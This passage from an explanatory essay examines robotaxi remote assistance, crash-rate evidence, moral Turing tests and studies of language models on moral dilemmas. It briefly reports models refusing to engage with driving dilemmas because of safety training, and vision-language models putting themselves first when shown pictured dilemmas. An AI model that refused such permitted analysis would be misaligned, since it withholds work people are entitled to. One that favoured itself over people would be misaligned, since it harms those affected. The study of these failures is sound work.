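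With about ten seconds or more, most drivers can take over on an ordinary road if the car warns them and keeps driving safely while they prepare. If the car fails without warning, a driver who is not watching may not use the time at all. The 5.6 seconds in Tempe were probably enough for an attentive operator, but they did not help Vasquez. When there is a minute or more to decide, speed is no longer the main obstacle, and the supervisor needs independent evidence and a real chance to disagree with the machine.

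## Whether a machine can stop and ask a human

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When its software is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a person in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away and wait for an answer. Wallach and Allen discussed the suggestion that a robot in difficulty should stop and wait for a human, but treated it mainly as a puzzle about autonomy. Robotaxi companies now rely on this approach every day on public roads, in its largest test so far.

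Much of what the public knows about the practice comes from seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who wants tighter rules for driverless cars. In February 2026 he asked the companies how their remote staff work, and he later published the replies together. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo also sent a long letter.

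### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble. They wait for a car to send a request, which Waymo's letter to Markey describes roughly as follows:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this as a precaution even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The request goes to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task.
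3. The agent answers. Simple tasks include checking whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Waymo's software still controls the driving while it requests help from a human agent, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of these requests itself before an agent replies. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a route an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to cross it.

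Waymo's 2024 explanation of the service shows agents looking at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a computer model of the scene. The agents add human judgment, but they mostly have the same evidence as the car. They can't see past a lorry that is blocking the cameras, for example.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A specialised American team handles crashes, the police and towing. It can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 staff had done this only in training.

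A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. The human agent also needs time to look at the scene and respond, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

That is far too slow for an emergency. In the earlier example with a time budget of 0.8 seconds, an agent in the Philippines would have 0.3 seconds left to notice the pedestrian, understand the danger and reply. Waymo says in its letter that the requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time, and in Santa Monica the agent started work after the car had hit the girl.

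### What the other companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven replies and adds figures from later correspondence. Most of the companies describe a service much like Waymo's, but Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
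| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one outside the car's usual behaviour | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured answers | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car a short distance or, after trying everything else, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
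| Waymo | Give advice; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office criticises these differences because no federal standard defines how much delay is safe. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is reasonable for Tesla, whose staff can take control of a car as a last resort, though only when it is stationary or nearly so. Delay matters much less when staff are advising a car that is standing still and checks the road again before it moves.

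Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. A licence is weak evidence that someone can interpret an unusual scene on a screen, but agents need to know the rules where the car is driving to answer some questions, such as when to stop for a school bus.

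More seriously, none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, but those are shares of an unknown total. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most of them on its own. That is a fair point, but Waymo could publish how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. Outsiders would then have some idea of how much the cars depend on people's judgment, and of what might happen if those people were suddenly busy.

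Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and is working on legislation to regulate it.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car also asked a human agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and that slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

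Invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer

*70 × 3 = 210 requests a minute*

On an ordinary day this would be ample. Over a week it comes to about 2.1 million answers, or one for every two miles that Waymo's fleet drives. Now suppose that the lights fail and 600 cars each ask for confirmation once a minute. The agents fall behind by

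*600 − 210 = 390 requests a minute*

After ten minutes, 3,900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly 19 minutes for an answer if the agents take them in order.

This assumes that cars keep sending requests while they wait. If each car instead waits for its answer, drives for a minute and then asks again, the queue stops growing. It settles at about 390 stationary cars while the other 210 drive, and each wait lasts a little under two minutes. That is much better, but two-thirds of the fleet is still blocking the road at any moment.

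Hiring more agents is an expensive way to fix this. Keeping up with 600 requests a minute would take 200 agents, nearly three times as many as before, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. Having the cars ask a third as often would work about as well. Another option, described in Zoox's letter, is to offer fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy. In the example, that would mean taking 390 of the 600 cars off the road.

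The average rate of requests does not show how many cars may ask for help at once, because requests are not always independent. A plastic bag in the road affects only the cars on that street, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help within minutes. A flood, an earthquake or a faulty software update would do the same.

Soon after the jams, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended. Or Waymo might have had more requests than its staff could handle and a poor system for sorting and assigning them, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Waymo's account supports the idea that requests exceeded capacity, but doesn't describe how the company ranked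 them. Ranking matters because some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering a blocked car's request doesn't get it moving while the car in front is still waiting for help.

Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a junction or a moving lane has reached safety. Engineers classify a car as "level 4" if it can deal with its own difficulties without a person ready to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which depends on such a person. He wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover what happens when remote assistants are overwhelmed.

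As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in stages. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Its engineers have therefore taken over a decision that its agents had been making one car at a time. This is sensible where the rule for a junction is clear, but an engineer's mistake would affect every car at once.

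### A wrong answer in Austin

The cars in San Francisco had to wait too long for an answer. The car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 got an answer in time to use it, but the answer was wrong. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. with its signals on to pick up children on an undivided road, where Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

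The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed before an agent in Michigan answered the Waymo car's question about the signals. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed illegally, and nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop, and would probably have stayed within the law if it had waited for the lights to go off instead of asking anyone. Two explanations raised by Markey's office, that the agent had no American licence or that a slow connection showed the agent outdated pictures, look unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's connections are fastest, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The agent may have been careless, or the pictures may have been unclear. Waymo measures its agents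 on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but the NTSB has not said why this answer was wrong.

Markey's office thinks the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance may be true in fewer cases than it suggests. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. An answer to a factual question is harder to reject, because the car asked only after failing to determine the answer itself. Once the software accepted that the bus had no active signals, it had no legal reason to stay where it was, and there may have been no one in its path.

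A car could still give some weight to its own evidence. Suppose that its software is 80 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After the agent says "No", the chance that the signals are active is

*(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17*

Saving half a minute doesn't justify a one-in-six chance of driving illegally past children. The car could wait, or ask a second agent. If the second also said "No", the chance would fall to about 1 per cent, provided the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures. The EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a remote identification has the same weakness.

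### Cars that never asked

The passing on 12 January was one of many, and the agent's mistake does not explain most of them. The best-documented cause was a fault in Waymo's software, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

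The software in these cases did not classify the situation as uncertain. It had two instructions, to stay stopped for a school bus and to keep out of a bus's way, and it prioritised the wrong one. If a machine asks for help only when it detects uncertainty, a human agent can't protect against mistakes it makes with high confidence. This is a practical form of Wallach's "frames problem", since the car has to recognise that a situation needs care before it can consult anyone.

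Investigators and the company took more than a year over the problem, and have not finished:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car in Atlanta stops for a school bus, then drives around it, close to children getting off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs corrected software across the fleet |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year |
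| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 9 November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall worked |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the details of the Atlanta case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. In its letter of 20 November, which NHTSA later posted, the Austin district said that five of the 19 incidents happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Claims Journal, 2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it on all its cars until 17 November. That delay cannot explain the passings in January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives totals of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by the end of that month. The Atlanta count begins in May 2025,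 three months before the faulty release, so there may have been more than one cause from the start.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. This form of confinement would have worked whether the software or the agents were at fault. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson. Waymo's safety chief replied that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. He also praised the district for reporting a fall in violations by human drivers, which had once exceeded 10,000 a year. He may be right that the cars do better, but a fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

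NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and when each car in the series of incidents had requested help. The answers would show how many of the passings involved a remote agent. Most of the incidents now under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January case.

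### Questions that can wait

Remote assistance suits unusual questions that are hard for software but easy for a person, such as whether a police officer's gesture means "go" or whether cones close one lane or the whole road. The machine also needs somewhere to wait without causing harm. Interiano reports that Aurora's trucks must remain safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the motorway. That is a good test for any machine that relies on advice. Scheutz's care robot would fail it, because its patient stays in pain while the connection is down.

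The harm from waiting depends heavily on where the machine stops. Waiting twenty seconds at the kerb of a quiet street does almost no harm. On a road where traffic moves at 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until the driver is 80 metres away, they will hit it at about 55 km/h. An agent using Waymo's 2 mph tool would need about 17 seconds to move the car 15 metres to safety. A stopped car can also harm people elsewhere if it forces an ambulance to take another route. Smith thinks that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies by spending public time on the companies' problems.

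Faster networks and better-trained agents could shorten the queue and reduce the number of wrong answers, but they would not make the service useful for a decision that must be made within a second. A person in a remote office can affect such a decision only by supplying information well before it arises. Waymo's power-cut update partly works this way, since a car that already has information about the outage has less need to request help at the junction. An agent could similarly alert every car near a school that a fair is ending, so that the cars slow down before any children run into the road. If a child does run out, the car's software still determines how it responds.

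## Whether machines choose well in the seconds only they can use

Whether that response is good depends on what people want from it. They may want the car to hurt as few people as possible, but also to spread the remaining harm fairly or to act on reasons that a thoughtful person would accept. A car can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and that driverless cars would injure 15 people in cars and 25 pedestrians. Injuries would fall from 100 to 40, but pedestrians would be in more danger. A car can also do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as by slowing down for a school sign instead of for children.

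Crash records can show whether fewer people get hurt and, to some extent, who gets hurt. They show much less about why a car acted as it did, so philosophers and psychologists have looked for other tests.

### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed the best-known of these in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). The test is adapted from Alan Turing's, which a computer passes if a judge cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. In the simplest moral version, the judge talks to a person and a machine about right and wrong. This tests only what the machine says, and a machine that speaks well about kindness may still drive badly. In another version, the judge instead compares descriptions of what the person and the machine did, but a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore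 suggested a *comparative* moral Turing test, which the machine passes if the judge does not rate its actions as less moral than the person's.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both tests on the language model GPT-4. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, was or was not wrong. In each pair, a student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants who did not know that a computer was involved rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 passed the comparative test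 but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

This is weak evidence about emergencies, because the passages explain what is wrong with somebody else's action and GPT-4 had no deadline. Human behaviour is also a particularly low standard for split-second decisions, since a driver with half a second acts mostly on reflex. A machine that froze or swerved into the wrong lane as often as people do would pass a test that compares it with them. If judges look at overall performance, a machine could also pass after braking sensibly a thousand times and then doing something terrible that no person would do, because its average would hardly change.

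Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, call the test insufficient and propose verification instead. Designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly, so that others could check how it reaches decisions. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. People do judge one another's morals largely by behaviour, but engineers can inspect a machine's workings and rerun its decisions with the facts changed, which they cannot do with a person, so there is little reason to judge it by behaviour alone. Verification is also limited, because a system with excellent norms can still apply them to the wrong facts.

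### Crash rates

The largest body of evidence on avoiding harm comes from Waymo. The company reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crash rate with a *benchmark*, the crash rate of human-driven cars in the same places. It calculates the benchmark from police records and official estimates of distance driven, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it.

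In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported its own analysis of Waymo's earlier driving.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% lower |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
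| | | Injury to a pedestrian | 93% lower |
| | | Injury to a cyclist | 86% lower |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Serious enough for most people to tell the police | 68% lower |
| | | Any injury | 81% lower |

Both analyses required judgments that affect the result. American drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that adjustment, its cars' injury rate would be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

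IIHS had the opposite problem, because until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, which left 736 crashes across several companies. They judged that people would typically have reported only 22 per cent of them. Of the crashes they judged reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. If the researchers had excluded too many and the true number were 96, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 52 per cent lower than the human rate. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

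Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist at The Verge, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One concern is the benchmark, which includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A city could reduce crashes by getting those drivers off the road instead of buying robotaxis. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The comparison is fair for measuring that effect, but it doesn't show whether the cars are better than a good driver.

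But the gap in injuries is too large for bad drivers to explain easily. To match Waymo's injury rate, human drivers would have to avoid 82 per cent of their injury crashes without driving any less. Newer cars do not explain it either. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent models.

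IIHS's president, David Harkey, concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The good results therefore come from one company driving in cities without much snow, and Waymo's own comparison excludes freeway driving.

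### Rare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

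A simplified calculation shows why. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 2.7 over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if driverless cars were exactly as deadly, the chance of their having none would be

*e^−2.7 = 0.07*

or 7 per cent, so even a perfect record could be luck. Waymo's record is not perfect if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died.

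Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide clearer evidence. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it does not rule out a rare fault that has not yet appeared or one that a future software update might introduce.

Crash rates also cover all of a car's driving, most of which involves no emergency. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes. Much of this reduction probably comes from keeping to the speed limit, stopping at red lights and never driving drunk, all of which prevent emergencies.

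Waymo has some evidence about emergencies themselves. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. The second figure is closer to a test of split-second decisions, and it is impressive if the simulations are realistic. But Waymo ran them itself, and they measure how well the software avoids a collision, not how it chooses whom to hit.

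### Two collisions

The NTSB reports that before the collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger beside the elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. The road was dry and the light was good. The car was travelling at 17 mph, within the 25 mph limit, but it hit the girl only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. It came to rest in its lane almost immediately. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* adds that, according to police, she crossed away from the crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard.

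Separately, Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl much harder, at about 14 mph rather than under 6. The company says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If the car and the human driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car would need to start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier to produce that difference, which is a plausible advantage for a computer over a person. Waymo's collision research uses an imaginary driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, which is a demanding comparison for the final second. But it does not settle whether a careful person would have approached at 17 mph.

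A small reduction in speed would have mattered. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping completely from

*√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph*

If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph and had started braking at the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her. So even if Waymo is right about the software's reaction, the car may have made its worst choice several seconds earlier.

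On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal, then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her at nearly its full speed of about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to reach the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

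Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had failed to track the woman's position at the moment of impact and had classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. After a minor side collision, pulling over is reasonable because it clears the lane. The woman's legs remained visible to one camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

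| | Waymo in Santa Monica | Cruise in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Before the impact | Detected a child and braked | Detected a pedestrian and braked late |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph, according to Waymo | About 19 mph |
| After the impact | Stopped in its lane, and later moved to the kerb when a remote agent directed it there | Registered a side collision and pulled over |
| Injuries | Minor | Severe |

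A faster reaction might have reduced the force of the Cruise car's first impact, but it would not have prevented the dragging. The car had already stopped and did not need to move again within a second or even a minute. The software applied a rule that was sensible for side collisions to a situation where it was disastrous. Weighing harms more carefully would not have helped either, because the software's model of the scene did not include a person under the car. The Waymo cars that passed school buses made a different mistake, but some of them also drove on without registering any uncertainty.

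Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 to 100 million miles under the old software. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so the chance of such a crash happening by then was between 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise had previously published figures in which its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. Those figures could have been accurate without revealing this fault.

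### Language models on moral dilemmas

Neither car had to choose between victims. Real crashes rarely offer a clear example of such a choice, so researchers have put these choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest recent test. It covered 75 versions of these models, most of which answered 10,000 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors changed a model's choices, for instance how much more often the model spared young people than elderly people. He then combined each model's differences from the average human answers into a single distance.

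Larger models came closer to people:

*distance from human answers ∝ (size of the model)^−0.10*

A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounts for only about half of the variation in the results, and Takemoto had to use estimates for commercial models whose makers keep their size secret. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also came closer to the human average.

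However, a model that matches people more closely does not necessarily make better moral choices. Measuring the match is in effect another moral Turing test, with the public's answers as the standard. A model that matched people perfectly would spare the young at the expense of the old, which German law forbids a car to do.

The models' choices also differ. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) had four of them choose between younger and older patients in a triage task. GPT-5.2 chose the younger patients 57 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 chose them 90 per cent of the time. A manufacturer that used one of these models to make such choices would be setting a policy on age, perhaps without noticing.

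*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models' answers favoured doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people's did. In a second study with 490 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a car should swerve and when asked whether it should stay in its lane. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that people did not show this bias towards "no".

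### Stability under rewording

Small changes of wording usually make little difference to a model's moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 per cent of the time when asked the same question again. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased problems. In one problem, rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model chooses which to move under cover first.

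Other changes matter much more. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflict from a different point of view, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. The format of the question mattered most. They asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or gave no instructions, and a model reached the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7 per cent of the time.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models about 14 dilemmas, sometimes proposing that people should take a given action and sometimes that they should not. Four small models appeared to support the action 24 per cent of the time under the first wording and 77 per cent under the second. Commercial models were mostly steadier. The true swing is probably smaller, because a model that rejects a ban on an action does not necessarily support the action, and Elkins and Chun found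 that yes-or-no scoring overstated support by 38 per cent. But human coders confirmed the instability.

These results are compatible if the models are robust to noise but sensitive to how a case is presented. For a car, the equivalent of a different point of view might be a different camera angle or description of the scene. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Models that chose fairly consistently when they read about a dilemma became less sensitive to the number of people at stake, and more likely to put themselves first, when they saw it in pictures.

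Instructions can shift the answers too. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), models changed their driving choices when told to answer as a particular kind of person, and a political identity had the largest effect. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to engage with driving dilemmas at first because of their safety training. If a model controlling a moving car refused to choose, the car would still follow some path.

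### How quickly the models answer

Models related to these chatbots already help to drive cars. Waymo said in December 2025 that its software uses a *vision-language model*, which interprets images as well as text, to make sense of unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A separate, faster component handles quick reactions. Nvidia reported the same year that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that gives short written reasons for its manoeuvres, took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests. Such a model could act within the 0.8 seconds available in the earlier braking example, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 metres before it responded. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose models as drivers, for instance in *DrivingBench* (2026), which uses a Toyota Corolla.

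The dilemma studies used written or pictured cases, with no car to control, so they did not test models under those conditions. Many of the models would have been far too slow. A chatbot that produces 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second can write about 60 words in 0.8 seconds. If it first reasons for 1,000 tokens, it needs ten seconds before it starts to answer. Takemoto gave the reasoning models half as many dilemmas because they took longer.

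In Elkins and Chun's tests, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons was 57 per cent less sensitive to the framing of the question than the version that does not. A car in an emergency would have to use something closer to the quick, less stable version. Engineers could have a slow model work through many dilemmas and then train a fast one to copy its answers, but somebody would still have to decide in advance which answers were good enough to copy.

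*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes something similar, a separate component that learns from human judgments of 200 collision scenarios. Its developers train one version to minimise casualties and another to follow Kant's ban on using people merely as a means, and report that the component does not learn the two theories equally well from human feedback. Santa Monica and San Francisco are counterexamples to their claim that every imminent collision is in some form a trolley problem, because in both cases the right action was clear to anyone who knew the facts. 200 scenarios are also far too few to show how the component would behave in traffic.

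### What crash records leave out

A driverless car sometimes trades one person's safety against another's, most often when it brakes hard for someone ahead and a driver behind cannot stop. Waymo's figures offer slight evidence of this. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of its cars' roughly 183 injury crashes, and they are only 48 per cent less common than for human drivers, while crashes that injure pedestrians are 93 per cent less common. Airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 95 per cent less often than the benchmark rate, but crashes in which any vehicle's airbags went off were only 82 per cent less common. People inside the robotaxis may therefore be gaining more than people in the vehicles around them.

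A crash that sets off only the other vehicle's airbag may not be the robotaxi's fault. This is usually what happens when an inattentive driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and no software in the robotaxi could prevent every such crash. But some of these crashes may have happened because a Waymo car braked suddenly for a pedestrian, or for a plastic bag that it mistook for one. Braking for a pedestrian would usually be right even if it caused a minor collision behind, while braking for a plastic bag would be wrong. The public figures do not separate these cases, or even show which vehicle ran into the other.

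For each emergency stop, the records from Waymo's cars could show the software's confidence that it had detected a person, how close the following car was, and which other paths the software rejected. From a few thousand such records, an investigator could work out how much risk the software accepts for the driver in the following car to protect someone ahead. Outsiders have good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but without these records they have very little evidence about how the cars choose when they cannot protect everyone.

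## Whether the speed is forced or chosen

A driverless car that has to brake for a child cannot wait for advice, but many programs act just as fast when a delay would hurt nobody. Peter Danielson pointed out this difference in his review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. The book's word "(ro)bots" covers both the control systems of a power grid and programs that search the web for personal information. A grid can collapse within seconds, as the 2003 blackout showed. Danielson objects that grouping the data-mining programs with grid controls makes them seem urgent when they are not. The companies that run them cannot use lack of time as an excuse to avoid human oversight, even if it is expensive.

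He studied the industry and reports that companies routinely treated a call to a toll-free number as consent to use the caller's personal information. He would not believe such a company if it claimed its software now protected privacy through built-in moral competence. He also thinks respect for privacy should be easier to build into software than into a robot, because a company can log every access to its records.

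His objection suggests a test for any machine that acts without a person's approval:

*Would waiting for a person cause harm, or would it only cost somebody money or an advantage?*

Delaying a data-mining program by an hour makes a marketing list an hour late, but an overloaded power line may burn out if its relay waits a few seconds. Some cases are less clear. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer until the morning may save one customer from a fraudster and make another miss a rent payment, so it has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a wrong decision.

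### The flash crash and trading halts

Financial markets are a good place to apply the test, because exchanges can stop trading and sometimes do. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered very quickly. The Dow Jones index was at one point about 9 per cent down on the day, but closed about 3 per cent down. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

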